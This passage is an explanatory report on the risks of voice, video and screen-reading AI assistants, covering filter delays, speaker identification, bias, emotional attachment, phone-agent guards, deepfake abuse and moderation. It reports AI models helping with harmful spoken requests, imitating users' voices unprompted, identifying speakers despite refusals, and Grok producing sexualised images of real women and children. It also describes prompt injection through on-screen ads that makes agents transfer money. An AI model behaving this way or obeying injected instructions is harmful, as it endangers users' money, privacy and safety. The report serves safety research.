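Earlier methods of this kind did less well. Pan and colleagues tested ShiftDC, which also uses the difference between a model's internal numbers for text and for other media. It reduced harmful answers in MiniCPM-o 2.6 from 62% to 40% for images with text, but only from 61% to 53% when speech was added. MARS may do little for a model that learned few refusals from text, because it strengthens refusals the model already has. It also has to run alongside the model, and someone who downloads an open-weight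 model can leave it out.

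## What new risks come with an assistant that listens, watches and acts?

Nearly all the tests described so far gave a model a complete request and scored its complete answer. In a live conversation, an assistant may start talking before the user has finished, and the user hears each word almost as soon as the model produces it. Besides the request, the assistant also receives the sound of the user's voice, other people's voices, and whatever is on screen or in front of the camera. If it can send messages or make payments, its mistakes can have effects outside the conversation.

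### Why a filter has so little time

People in conversation usually leave only a fraction of a second between turns. GPT-4o replied to speech after 320 milliseconds on average, which is close to human speed, according to OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024). *VoiceSHIELD-Small* (2026) reports 180 to 220 milliseconds for transcribing speech and another 50 to 100 for checking the transcript with a small classifier. Running both steps before every reply would nearly double GPT-4o's delay.

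Checking the audio itself can detect things a transcript leaves out, such as a child's voice or a gunshot, but it takes longer. In *AudioGuard*, Kang, Fang and Li (2026) measured about 1.4 seconds per clip for their own guard and 3.2 seconds for Gemini 3 acting as a judge over the internet. At 150 words a minute, an assistant that keeps talking during the check says three or four words in 1.4 seconds and eight in 3.2 seconds.

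The provider can delay the speech instead. *SentGuard* (2026) describes a filter for text that checks each finished sentence while the model writes the next one, and releases only those that pass. With speech, this would mostly delay the first sentence. A 15-word sentence takes six seconds to say, which is enough time to check the next one if the model writes faster than it talks.

A filter can also check every token and hold the output in a short buffer. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) measures whether such a filter can keep up with the model:

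ratio = time for one check ÷ time to generate one token

If the ratio is below 1, the verdict on each token arrives before the next token is due, so the service can stop there. But a few words are often not enough to tell whether a sentence is harmful, which is why *SentGuard* describes token-by-token verdicts as unstable.

OpenAI's current voice models, GPT-Live, make both approaches harder. They are *full-duplex*, meaning they can listen and speak at the same time. They became the default in ChatGPT's voice mode in July 2026, when more than 150 million people a week were using features such as voice chat and dictation, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-Live* (2026).

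*How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI* (Uberti and Malkani, 2026) describes a system in which sound travels on a fast path that slower software cannot delay. Parts of the safety system still need separate messages, so a server uses partial transcripts and timing to work out who is speaking and where each message ends. Its estimate for the latest message can change as more speech arrives. A filter that acts early may misjudge a fragment, while one that waits lets the user hear more before it acts.

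OpenAI checks both sides of the conversation as it happens, according to its *GPT-Live System Card* (2026). It can steer or interrupt the model while it is talking, play a spoken safety message, show sources of support on the screen, or, in higher-risk cases, end the conversation. The card does not report how much of a harmful answer users typically hear before an interruption.

A full-duplex model may also begin to answer before it receives the harmful part of a request. Xiao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *When Intent Arrives Late*, wrote 98 pairs of spoken requests that began with the same words but had either a harmless or a harmful ending. They inserted up to 1.5 seconds of silence before the ending. With the longest silence, the four models they tested started talking too soon in 36% to 96% of sessions.

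Three of the models also helped with more of the harmful versions. VoiceChat-11B, the most cautious, began to help with 12 of the 98, up from 3 without the silence, while its help with harmless requests hardly changed. The fourth model, FLM-Audio, helped less with both harmful and harmless requests. In a test with 25 of the pairs, Xiao and colleagues moved the silence to after the harmful part. The models then almost never started too soon, so the silence alone was not the cause. However, the researchers counted any start on the task as help, even a clarifying question, so the answers they counted were not necessarily dangerous. They did not test GPT-Live.

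### Copying, recognising and judging voices

OpenAI's 2024 system card for GPT-4o listed several risks that a text model does not have. In rare cases during testing, the model imitated the user's voice in its reply without being asked to. This likely happened because the model continues a sequence of sounds that includes the user's voice.

OpenAI trained the model to use only preset voices it had created with voice actors. It also added a classifier that compares the output with the chosen voice during the conversation and stops the output if they don't match. In internal tests, the classifier caught every meaningful deviation. About 4% of its alarms in English and 5% in other languages were false, and a false alarm can cut off a harmless conversation. GPT-Live also uses only preset voices. These measures do not stop criminals from cloning voices with other software.

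The second risk was that the model might identify people by their voices. OpenAI trained GPT-4o to refuse requests to do this, which raised the rate of correct refusals from 83% to 98%. The model could still name the source of a famous quotation, because that depends on the words rather than the voice.

The third risk was that the model might draw conclusions about a speaker that a voice cannot support, for example about intelligence or religion. OpenAI trained it to refuse requests for such conclusions and to answer questions about accents cautiously. It responded correctly 84% of the time, up from 60%.

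Researchers at Princeton found that these refusals were easy to get around (He, Qi and colleagues, 2025, *The Model Hears You*). They collected recordings of 12 public figures from videos published after GPT-4o's training data ended, and removed every clip whose speaker the model could identify from a transcript. With the researchers' instructions, GPT-4o refused between 1.5% and 16.1% of the requests, depending on the speaker. When it answered, it was right every time for Donald Trump, 72% of the time for Kamala Harris and 11.5% of the time for the poet Ocean Vuong. The test does not show whether the model could recognise private individuals, whose voices are probably much rarer in its training data.

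The wording of a request can matter as much as its purpose. In *A Preliminary Exploration with GPT-4o Voice Mode* (2025), GPT-4o refused nearly every request to guess a speaker's age or gender. But when given two versions of essentially the same speaker-verification task, it tended to refuse one and answer the other. OpenAI's 98% figure may therefore not hold for requests worded differently from its own.

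A speaker's voice can also influence an assistant's answer when the question isn't about the voice. He et al. played GPT-4o the sentence "I consider myself a great construction worker" in 43 synthetic voices and asked whether to promote the speaker. The model recommended promotion for 13 of the 20 male voices and 8 of the 23 female ones. The gap was smaller for a make-up salesperson, and some other versions of the test showed little or no bias. With so few voices, some of the difference could be due to chance. But the words were identical, so a model given only a transcript would have had no basis for treating the speakers differently.

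In another test, He and colleagues told the model to refuse if anyone asked it to infer emotions in a workplace, then asked it to do so for a law firm. It refused for only 43% of the recordings. When it received transcripts instead, it refused every time.

They recommend the *principle of least privilege*, a computer security rule that each part of a system should have only the access it needs. For example, a restaurant booking service can work from a transcript, but a pronunciation tutor needs the audio.

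OpenAI has published less about these risks for GPT-Live. Its testers tried impersonation, speaker identification and inferences about sensitive traits, and the company reports that the model already complied with its policies on impersonation and voice cloning. The card gives scores for eight categories, including self-harm and sexual content, but none for recognising speakers or inferring traits from their voices, so outsiders can't tell whether GPT-Live does better than GPT-4o on either.

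### Who gets worse results

Assistants can also work less well for some groups of people than for others. In 2024, OpenAI tested GPT-4o with 27 English voices from many countries. It found that the model did slightly worse with these voices than with its preset voices, but the difference was not significant.

Elobaid found much larger gaps between groups in a 2026 study of four omni models: Gemini 2.5 Flash and small versions of Gemma 3n, Qwen2.5-Omni and Phi-4 Multimodal. The models had to estimate traits from faces and voices, match faces, recognise activities in video, identify languages and transcribe speech. Each group, such as women or people over 50, had 120 samples in the image and sound tasks and 20 in the video tasks. Elobaid measured bias by how widely accuracy varied between groups.

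Differences in accuracy between groups were largest for audio. On one set of recordings, Gemini estimated age to within five years for 95% of speakers aged 18 to 29, but for only 10% to 26% of speakers in older groups. It placed more than half of all speakers in the youngest group. On another set it often answered "35", so it was right for 90% of people in their thirties and for nobody over 50. Phi-4 labelled nearly everyone in the first set female and identified only 1.7% of the men correctly. An assistant that relied on such estimates to protect teenagers would misjudge many people.

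Transcription errors are a more direct problem, because an assistant that mishears a request may carry out the wrong one. On short recordings, Gemini's word accuracy was 82% for English but 43% for Tamil and 36% for Telugu. On longer recordings in six languages, including English but not Tamil or Telugu, its accuracy was between 78% and 89%. Gemma transcribed about a fifth of the longer English recordings in Russian, apparently because the speakers were reading from a Dostoevsky novel that mentions Saint Petersburg.

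Activity recognition in video varied little between groups, but 20 samples per group are too few to rule out moderate differences. With 120 samples, an accuracy of 50% has a margin of error of about 9 percentage points, much smaller than the largest gaps in the sound tasks. The study tested older models, three of them small enough for a phone or laptop, so its exact figures may not apply to the latest assistants.

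### Does a human voice make people more attached?

During early tests of GPT-4o, OpenAI noticed users talking to it as if they had a bond with it, saying things like "This is our last day together." The company feared that a realistic voice might lead people to trust the model too much or to rely on it instead of other people. It also studied whether the voice was unusually persuasive by measuring changes in the political opinions of more than 3,800 people. Recordings of the model changed opinions 78% as much as recordings of a person, and conversations with it changed them 65% as much as conversations with a person, though hardly any effect remained a week later.

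*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, reports the largest trial of voice and attachment. The researchers asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice.

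Fang and colleagues found that voice users were less lonely, less emotionally dependent on the chatbot and less likely to use it compulsively than text users who spent the same amount of time with it. The differences were small. On a loneliness scale from 1 to 4, the neutral voice had an advantage of 0.04 points over text and the engaging voice 0.03. The advantages of voice shrank with longer daily use, and heavy users of the neutral voice socialised less and reported more compulsive use than heavy users of text.

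Comparing people who used the chatbot for the same amount of time may hide part of voice's effect, because voice led people to talk for longer. They averaged 4.4 minutes a day with text, 5.6 with the neutral voice and 6.2 with the engaging one. People who used the chatbot more also ended the study lonelier and more dependent on it. If the extra time caused some of that, the comparison misses a harm that voice causes indirectly. But the researchers did not control how long people talked, so something else, such as a difficult month, could explain both the longer use and the loneliness.

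The trial also did not separate the effect of sound from the effect of personality. The instructions published in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) told the engaging voice to be "delightful, spirited, and captivating" and to reflect the user's emotions, and told the neutral voice to be formal and emotionally restrained. The text version kept ChatGPT's usual manner. The groups therefore received different answers as well as different sounds. Testing voice alone would require giving people identical answers in text and speech. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether using one is better or worse than using none.

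Later studies have not filled this gap. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) analyses a four-week trial with the same design, but the trial compared text and voice for other research goals. The paper does show that the topic matters, since about 43% of conversations on assigned personal topics involved emotional support, compared with 10% when people chose their own topics.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, tested what happens when people stop using AI assistants by blocking access for 625 regular ChatGPT users, for either two weeks or one day. The two-week group became less lonely than the one-day group by 0.10 standard deviations, a small effect, and met more people in person. Two weeks after the trial ended, the gap in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations, though only 442 people answered that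 survey.

Participants knew which group they were in, so their expectations may have influenced their answers. They mostly used ChatGPT for practical tasks, and some said they asked friends or colleagues for help instead during the break. An assistant may therefore increase loneliness by replacing everyday requests to other people, whether or not it has a voice. Zhao and colleagues did not compare voice with text.

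*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes experiments in which companion chatbots relieved loneliness for a while, about as well as talking to a stranger did. In another study, daily texting with a chatbot helped less than texting with another person, but the people texting each other had met briefly beforehand.

OpenAI's tests of GPT-Live gave mixed results on emotional reliance. In artificial conversations, the share of acceptable answers rose from 72% with the older voice model to 91%. On requests from real users, the share fell from 88% to 82%, although a drop that size could be chance. OpenAI had chosen real requests that the older models handled badly, which should have favored the new model. OpenAI has since begun to monitor emotional reliance over longer periods.

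### Instructions from the surroundings

An assistant that watches a screen or listens to a room receives words from many people besides its user. The model processes everything it receives, including the user's request, as one sequence. Software can mark which part came from the user, but the model learns to prioritize that part only from training examples, which do not guarantee that it will. It may therefore treat a sentence in an advertisement or on television as an instruction, which is prompt injection through images or sound.

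The user may not notice such instructions. A person who asks a chatbot to summarise a web page has chosen the page, but a screenshot may also contain notifications, comments and messages from strangers, and a microphone picks up anyone nearby. Of the 65 studies that Jain and colleagues compared, 14 were mainly about taking control of a model's behaviour, but few of the 65 involved sound.

Sound makes it especially hard to separate the user from the surroundings. A plain transcript can mix two speakers' words, so a model that receives only the transcript may be unable to tell that someone else gave an instruction. A model that receives the sound could compare the speaker's voice with the owner's, but it would then need access to the kind of voice information that He and colleagues want to restrict. A separate program could make this comparison and pass on only the owner's words, though a good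 imitation might fool it.

The possible damage depends on what the assistant can do. Prompt injection in a chatbot that only talks produces a bad answer, which the user may recognise and ignore. A *phone agent*, a program that carries out tasks by tapping and typing in apps, often works on a phone already signed in to its owner's email, messages and bank. *MobileGrail* (Zhang, Li and Chen, 2026) gives the example of an on-screen advertisement that causes an agent to transfer money or forward private messages. The user may learn of this only afterwards, when it may be impossible to undo.

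### A guard that checks every action

MobileGrail, released in November 2026, is a small guard model (2 billion weights in its larger version) that checks an agent's actions on the phone before they happen. For each proposed action, it receives the user's request, the current screen, up to three earlier steps and a short written record of the task. The record lists what the user authorised, any instructions that came from the screen instead, and what the agent has already completed. MobileGrail either allows the action or blocks it and tells the agent which limit it would have crossed.

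Suppose a user asks the agent to send money to a phone number that a friend shared in WhatsApp. The agent finds the number at step 2 but selects a different recipient at step 6. By then, the WhatsApp screen is too far back for the guard to receive, but the number is still in the record, so the guard can detect the mismatch. It can block the agent from step 6 until step 9, when pressing "Confirm" would send the money.

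The guard needs the record to tell authorised actions from unauthorised ones. Zhang and colleagues tested 35 pairs of identical actions, where the user had authorised only one action in each pair. The full guard judged both actions correctly in 22 pairs. Without the record's list of authorisations, it did so in only 7.

To train the guard, the researchers built a test environment with 32 Android apps, 22 of them imitations of real ones. Software behind the apps recorded the effect of every action, so the researchers could let an attack run to the end without costing anyone money and identify the exact step at which harm occurred. Many earlier guards had learned to treat any risky-looking step as unsafe, so they also blocked legitimate tasks.

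Gemini 3.8 Flash, a much larger model, wrote example judgments for 21,605 steps, and the small guard model learned to imitate them. In a second round of training, the guard gained two points for blocking an action that would complete a violation and lost two for allowing it. Earlier in the task, before there was any reason to intervene, it gained one point for allowing a step and lost one for blocking it. Between these stages, blocking earned no reward or penalty, so the guard could intervene early without labelling ordinary steps as harmful.

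The researchers tested the guard on 210 attacks, each paired with a harmless task that used the same operations. The table compares the 2-billion-weight version of the guard with Gemini and with the model they started from. "Blocked too early" means that the guard intervened before there was a good reason to.

| Guard | Violations stopped | Blocked too early | Harmless tasks interrupted | Median delay per action |
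|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original small model | 64.5% | 58.6% | 75.7% | Not given |
| MobileGrail after both rounds of training | 76.2% | 5.2% | 15.7% | Not given |
| MobileGrail, 4-bit version on a phone | 71.4% | 6.6% | 14.3% | 4.7 seconds |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash in the cloud | 95.5% | 13.4% | 7.6% | 5.1 seconds |

MobileGrail's most accurate version and its fastest version are different. The fastest takes 4.7 seconds per action. It had only the first round of training, writes shorter explanations and uses 4-bit weights. It is about as fast as the cloud model, Gemini, but allowed 19% of the violations, while Gemini allowed 3.4%. It also uses about 3.9 gigabytes of the phone's working memory and adds about 47 seconds to a ten-step task.

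After both rounds of training, MobileGrail stopped violations about as often in apps left out of its training (76.0%) as in apps it had trained on (76.7%).

In a second test, the guard checked the actions of an agent based on Qwen3.8-27B on 110 tasks. Fully successful attacks fell from 13 to 3. The agent also completed 58 tasks instead of 48, because it could continue after the guard blocked an action. Partly successful attacks rose from 12 to 18, because the researchers counted an attack as partial when the guard stopped it midway. GPT-6 Luna, a more capable agent, completed 67 tasks without a guard, and only 2 attacks fully succeeded against it, so choosing a better agent can help as much as adding this guard.

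Zhang and colleagues designed the guard to run on the phone so that the contents of private screens could stay there. But most phones cannot run an agent with 27 billion weights at the usual precision, and if the agent runs on a server, the phone has to send it those contents anyway.

### Asking first and limiting access

A guard that misses about one violation in five is not enough to protect a bank account by itself. The phone can also ask the user to confirm a payment, a purchase or the sharing of private files. The request should show the recipient and amount the app is about to use, not the agent's description, because an agent that has followed false instructions may also describe the action wrongly.

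Deciding when to ask the user for confirmation is difficult because the same button can do different things in different apps. "Send" completes a transfer in one app but only opens a confirmation screen in another. Zhang and colleagues found this distinction too hard for a small model to learn for every app, so they did not penalise their guard for marking such buttons as unsafe. Asking at every doubtful step would be safer, but people who see too many requests may start approving them without reading them.

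Limiting an agent's permissions reduces the harm from a mistaken approval or a missed attack. An agent that reads messages aloud does not need permission to send them, and one that compares prices does not need access to a bank card. OpenAI took this approach when it launched GPT-Live. The voice model could not run code, had little direct access to tools, and passed harder work to other models with their own safeguards. By early August 2026, however, ChatGPT's voice mode could control a user's computer through the desktop app, according to Uberti and Malkani.

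An agent that works by tapping the screen could also tap "Allow" on a permission request. The operating system therefore has to prevent the agent from completing some steps by itself, for example by requiring a fingerprint or a passcode the agent does not have.

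## What harm is done with generated voices and video?

Evidence of actual harm comes from hotlines, fraud complaints, samples of social media and records of political advertising, rather than from safety tests, which a model can fail without having hurt anyone. The totals from these sources can't be meaningfully added together because they are in different units, such as images, dollars or ads. For each harm, it also matters where the software ran, because a provider can shut down a hosted tool but not other people's copies of an open-weight model.

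### The Grok episode

Grok is a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, which also owns the social network X. It runs on xAI's servers and has a public account on X. In late December 2025, users began asking that account to edit photos of real women and children, for example by removing their clothes or putting them in bikinis or sexual poses. The account posted the results publicly.

In *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) trace the surge in interest to 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. From that day to 8 January, Grok posted more than 4.4 million images, about 14 times as many as in the previous nine days.

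Two groups estimated how many were sexual. Conger and colleagues used one AI model to detect women and another to detect sexual content in 525,000 of the images, then checked a selection by hand. They estimated that at least 41% of all the posts, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit, classified 65% of a random sample of 20,000 images from a slightly longer period as sexualised. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that the group applied this share to a total of 4.6 million images over 11 days, which gives about 3 million.

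With a sample that large, chance could shift the 65% by less than one percentage point. The estimates differ largely because they cover different things. The Center included men and children, and its definition covered anyone in underwear or swimwear.

Its sample contained 101 sexualised images of children:

101 ÷ 20,000 × 4.6 million ≈ 23,000

Chance affects this estimate more because there are so few images, and a reasonable range is about 19,000 to 28,000. The Center used an OpenAI model to sort the sample, but people checked every image of a child, according to Red Hot Cyber. The result is not a count of CSAM, because a picture of a child in swimwear may not meet the legal definition. Neither estimate can show how many people had agreed to the pictures, because software can't tell from an image whether its subject gave permission.

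X was slow to change the tool. Ars Technica's *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* (2026) reports that on 3 January X threatened to suspend users who prompted Grok to make illegal content, but announced no changes to Grok. On 8 January X limited the Grok account's image tools to paying users, which greatly reduced the number of images. On 14 January, after several governments had opened investigations, X said it had stopped the account from editing images of real people to put them in revealing clothing. DW reports that this restriction also applied to paying users, and that X began blocking some image requests based on the user's location.

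TechSpot (2026) mentions reports that the new limits were easy to bypass. About a week later, Conger and colleagues found that Grok mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. Grok's separate app and website still let people generate sexual content in private.

xAI hosted Grok and could have restricted it at any time, so the two-week delay was the company's choice. Outsiders could measure the abuse only because Grok's account posted in public, so their estimates exclude everything people made in the app and on the website.

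### "Nudify" apps

A *nudify* app turns a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude. In January 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, a US watchdog group, found 55 apps that could do this in Google's app store and 47 in Apple's, with some in both. Together, the apps had been downloaded an estimated 705 million times. This figure includes apps that also had other uses, such as swapping faces, so it doesn't measure how many people made nudes or how many were victims. It also excludes websites.

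Reports from victims give a better idea of the harm. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British organisation that finds CSAM and has it removed, helps run a service through which children in the UK can report sexual images of themselves. In the first half of 2026 the service received 420 reports of images that the child believed someone had faked, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according to the IWF's *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves* (2026). Analysts confirmed that 268 of the 420 involved illegal images. The reports include images faked with ordinary photo editing as well as AI, and part of the increase may be because more children know about the service.

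Many of the people who make such images are children themselves. The Internet Watch Foundation's *Harm without limits* (2026) cites a UK survey in which 12% of 13- to 17-year-olds had seen people their age use AI to make sexual pictures or videos of others. It also describes a Spanish case from 2023 in which 20 girls aged 11 to 17 came forward and investigators identified 11 boys who had made or shared the images. In South Korea in 2024, fake sexual images of people at more than 200 schools and universities spread through Telegram groups, and over 80% of those arrested were teenagers.

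Most teenagers are unlikely to install and configure an image model, so this harm probably comes mainly from apps and websites that run the model for them. But the model's developer may be unable to stop it, because anyone can put an open-weight model on rented servers and charge for access. An app store, a hosting company or a court would have to close such a service. Another way to intervene is to target advertising. Marsh, in *Sexualized images on X*, quotes a post on X that asks readers whether they have ever wanted to see a neighbour without clothes, and argues that the problem on X goes well beyond Grok.

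### Generated child sexual abuse material

The IWF publishes the most detailed counts of AI-generated CSAM. How fast the problem seems to be growing depends on what it counts.

| What the IWF counted | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports containing realistic AI-generated CSAM | 193 | 491 | +154% |
| Images and videos together | about 7,040 | 8,029 | +14% |
| Videos | 13 | 3,443 | 265 times as many |
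| Still images | about 7,030 | 4,586 | −35% |

The figures for reports come from The Independent's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026). The combined total and its 14% rise come from the Internet Watch Foundation's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026). The two approximate numbers follow from that rise and imply that the number of still images fell by about a third in 2025, while videos went from almost none to thousands.

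The IWF assessed 6,310 illegal AI-generated still images in the first half of 2026, about 40% more than in all of 2025, according to The Free Press Journal's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (2026).

AI-generated material is still a small part of what the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) handles. It made up 1% of the child sexual abuse images recorded in 2025, according to the IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery*, and about 5% of the videos, according to its *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Videos*. But the IWF put 65% of the AI videos in the most severe legal category, compared with 43% of other videos.

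These numbers cover only what analysts saw, which may be very different from what exists. Much of the material stays on private devices or moves through encrypted messages. Some creators produce large sets showing the same child, so a few people can change the count a lot. The pictures have become so realistic that analysts sometimes recognise one as generated only because they know the victim and know the scene never happened. They may therefore count some generated pictures of unfamiliar children as photographs.

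The material also harms real children who have already been abused. Offenders have trained models on pictures of a woman the IWF calls Olivia, who was abused between the ages of three and eight and is now in her twenties. They used *low-rank adaptation*, or LoRA, which leaves a model's original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. The IWF says that 20 to 30 pictures of a child and about 15 minutes on a home computer can be enough. The resulting file is small, easy to share, and works offline. In December 2025, analysts found 202 such models on one forum.

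The evidence about which tools offenders use is better for child sexual abuse material than for any other harm, and it points mainly to tools that run locally. Ó Ciardha, Buckley and Portnoff (2025), in *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, identify the release of open image generators in 2021 and 2022 as the point when misuse spread to people without technical skills. The IWF calls open-source software the "tool of choice" for offenders, because it runs on their own computers without filters or monitoring. Some forums warn members that hosted tools such as Grok could expose them to the police, and ban people who try to use those tools.

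This evidence is biased, though, because members of these forums are unusually careful and skilled. The IWF also has not published a breakdown of its images by the tool that made them, and it often can't identify the tool. In January 2026 an offender posted 16 images supposedly from Grok, three of them illegal under UK law, but the IWF could not verify their source.

Hosted services also contribute, though removing every hosted generator would leave the local ones working. Many websites generate a sexual video of a child from one photograph, and some subscription sites offer a choice of models based on particular children. Ordinary chatbots have also helped offenders who hid their purpose install and adjust image software.

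### Fraud with cloned voices and faces

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center first reported AI-related fraud separately in its 2025 figures. It received 22,364 complaints that referred to AI, with losses of $893 million, according to PPC Land. That was about 4% of the $20.9 billion in losses reported across all complaints.

According to AARP, an American organisation for older people, the FBI's total includes both calls in which a cloned voice imitates a relative in distress and fake videos that promote investments. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* reports that investment scams accounted for $632 million of the total. All other AI-related fraud, including distress calls, accounted for the remaining $261 million.

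The FBI has said its figures may be too low. A victim who never realises that a voice was synthetic has no reason to mention AI, and many victims never complain. But some people may blame AI when the caller was a good actor. Criminals ran both kinds of scam before voice cloning existed, so some of these victims would have lost their money anyway, and the total does not show how much fraud AI has added.

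Experiments show that cloned voices are convincing enough to fool listeners. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (2025), Sarah Barrington, Emily Cooper and Hany Farid played people real and cloned voices. Listeners judged a clone and its original to be the same person about 80% of the time. They correctly identified cloned voices as AI-generated only about 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

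In a real call, the victim knows the relative's voice much better than the listeners in this test knew the voices they heard, which could make the fraud harder. But the victim is also frightened, hears the voice over a telephone line and has no warning that it might be fake, all of which could make the fraud easier.

Fraud complaints rarely identify the software, so nobody can say what share of the losses came from hosted services. Some of these services make cloning easy. In March 2025 *Consumer Reports* found that four of six voice-cloning products had no technical means of checking that the speaker had agreed. A service could check by asking the speaker to read a new sentence aloud before it clones the voice. A criminal with an open voice model can skip that step, but someone who gets a suspicious call from a relative can guard against either kind of tool by calling the relative back on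 a known number.

### AI-generated political ads

Campaigns and their supporters spent at least $187 million on ads made with AI in the 2026 US midterm elections, and more than 90% of that money supported Republicans. These estimates come from the Wesleyan Media Project, a nonpartisan research group that tracks political advertising, as reported in NHPR's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026). The project had found less than $50,000 in such spending for the whole 2024 election cycle.

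By 11 October, the project had identified 220 ads made at least partly with AI, at a cost of $137 million. More than 70% of them carried no notice that they used AI, according to UA.News' *US campaigns spent over $137 million on AI ads* (2026), which summarises a report in Fortune. The project believes the true number of ads is almost certainly higher, because it can count only the ads it recognises as AI-made.

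The amount spent on AI ads and the number that lacked a notice don't measure deception, because the totals include ads that used AI only to replace stock footage of people shaking hands, and some of the most misleading ads carried a notice. IBTimes UK's *$137M AI Ad Deluge Hits US Midterms* (2026) describes an ad with an AI disclaimer that showed Abdul El-Sayed, a Democratic candidate for the Senate in Michigan, laughing at cards that read "Death to America" and "Celebrate 9/11". Another ad showed Senator Jon Ossoff having beauty treatments in a salon, without a disclaimer. In Texas, a generated version of the Democratic candidate James Talarico spoke words that Talarico never said.

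The evidence on whether the ads changed votes is weak. Strategists told NHPR that the ads had not made much difference, partly because many were absurd, such as one showing Democrats in ancient armour inside a Trojan horse. Many of the Republicans the ads supported lost, but they might have lost by more without the ads. Nobody ran an experiment that randomly assigned similar voters to see the ads or not, which would settle the question.

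In one such experiment on ordinary ads, Alexander Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck (2020) showed 49 campaign ads to about 34,000 people and found that an ad changed voting intentions by less than one percentage point on average. An AI-generated ad might do more if viewers believe an invented scene. Travis Ridout, a director of the Wesleyan project, warns that voters may recognise a video as artificial and still absorb its false claim. Even a small effect could decide a close race, and AI lets campaigns make more ads. One ad maker estimated that a scene once costing $2 million to film now costs about $200,000 to generate.

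The counts do not show whether the ads were made with hosted or local models. This distinction matters less for ads that campaigns pay to broadcast than for CSAM or fraud, because the sponsor is usually known and is accountable for the ad whatever software made it. Anonymous clips on social media have no such sponsor, and the Wesleyan figures provide little information about them.

### Making real recordings easier to deny

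Convincing fakes also help people who want to dismiss genuine evidence. When people know that software can produce realistic video, someone caught on camera can claim that the video is generated, and some viewers will start to doubt the video. Researchers call this advantage the *liar's dividend*. In August 2024, for example, Donald Trump claimed that a photograph of a crowd at a Kamala Harris rally was AI-generated, though thousands of people had attended and reporters had filmed them.

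The same excuse appears in criminal cases. The Internet Watch Foundation's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026) describes a "deepfake defence", in which offenders claim that a genuine recording of abuse was AI-generated and shows no real child. The IWF does not say how often defendants try this or how often it works.

The best experimental evidence suggests that politicians' denials of real scandals work better against written reports than against video. Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested this with more than 15,000 American adults for *The Liar's Dividend* (2025). Participants read about a real political scandal or saw it on video, and some then read the politician's statement that the story was false. The statement increased support for the politician among people who had read about the scandal, but had little effect among those who had seen the video.

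That result may be out of date, because the data come from 2020 to 2022, before most people had seen a realistic generated video. Trust in video may have fallen since then, and repeating the experiment with today's voters would test this. Restrictions on AI tools can't prevent these denials, because people can call a recording fake without using a model.

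## How well can sound and video be moderated?

Moderation means finding harmful material and deciding whether to block, label or remove it. AI services moderate requests and answers, while social networks moderate what people upload. Text is easy to check and search. In a video, the harm may be in a fraction of a second of footage, in a sound, or in the combination of images and words. Services can combine several methods, starting with the one that uses the fewest resources.

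### Matching known material

Services can catch known abuse material as people upload it by using perceptual hashes, the fingerprints Thiel used to search LAION-5B. According to OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind*, a guide for developers, a service needs both matching software and a list of hashes, and not every supplier offers both. PhotoDNA matches images, and YouTube's CSAI Match matches video. NCMEC, the IWF and other organisations supply hashes.

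Fingerprint matching is quick, but it misses new material. When a gunman broadcast the Christchurch mosque attacks live on Facebook in March 2019, no fingerprint of the video existed. Facebook reported that it removed 1.5 million copies in the first 24 hours, including 1.2 million that it blocked at upload. The other 300,000 appeared on the site before they were removed, partly because people had edited the video or filmed it from a screen, which changed the fingerprint.

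### Checking a transcript

A service can also transcribe the speech in a video and run a text filter on the result. An hour of continuous talk is only about 9,000 words, so the filter itself needs little compute. But it misses everything a plain transcript leaves out, and speakers can avoid forbidden words, for example by saying "unalive" instead of "kill".

Transcription errors make this method much weaker in some languages. Suppose the filter can recognise a threat only if two particular words are correct, and that errors are independent. With the word accuracy that Elobaid measured for Gemini 2.5 Flash on short recordings, the chance that both words survive is

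English: 0.82 × 0.82 ≈ 67%

Tamil: 0.43 × 0.43 ≈ 18%

Telugu: 0.36 × 0.36 ≈ 13%

Speech recognisers also make more mistakes with some accents and dialects. In 2020 Allison Koenecke and colleagues tested five commercial recognisers on American speakers. The software got 35% of words wrong for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. Recognisers have improved since then, but with a gap like this, a filter misses more threats made in the dialect it handles badly and is more likely to flag a harmless speaker because the software transcribed a word wrongly.

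### Examining sampled frames

To check the picture, a service can run an image classifier on still frames taken at regular intervals. If a scene is shorter than the interval,

chance of sampling the scene = length of the scene ÷ time between frames

If the service examines one frame every five seconds, it has a 2 ÷ 5 = 40% chance of sampling a two-second scene. Examining one every second guarantees that it samples the scene, but takes five times as much processing. The table shows the processing time for a platform that receives 100,000 hours of video a day, at 0.17 seconds per image, the speed of the filter for pictures of children that Creţu and colleagues tested.

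| Frames examined | Two-second scene sampled | Flash of 0.2 seconds sampled | Frames per hour of video | Processors needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One every 5 seconds | 40% | 4% | 720 | 142 |
| One every 2 seconds | 100% | 10% | 1,800 | 354 |
| One a second | 100% | 20% | 3,600 | 708 |
| All, at 30 a second | 100% | 100% | 108,000 | 21,250 |

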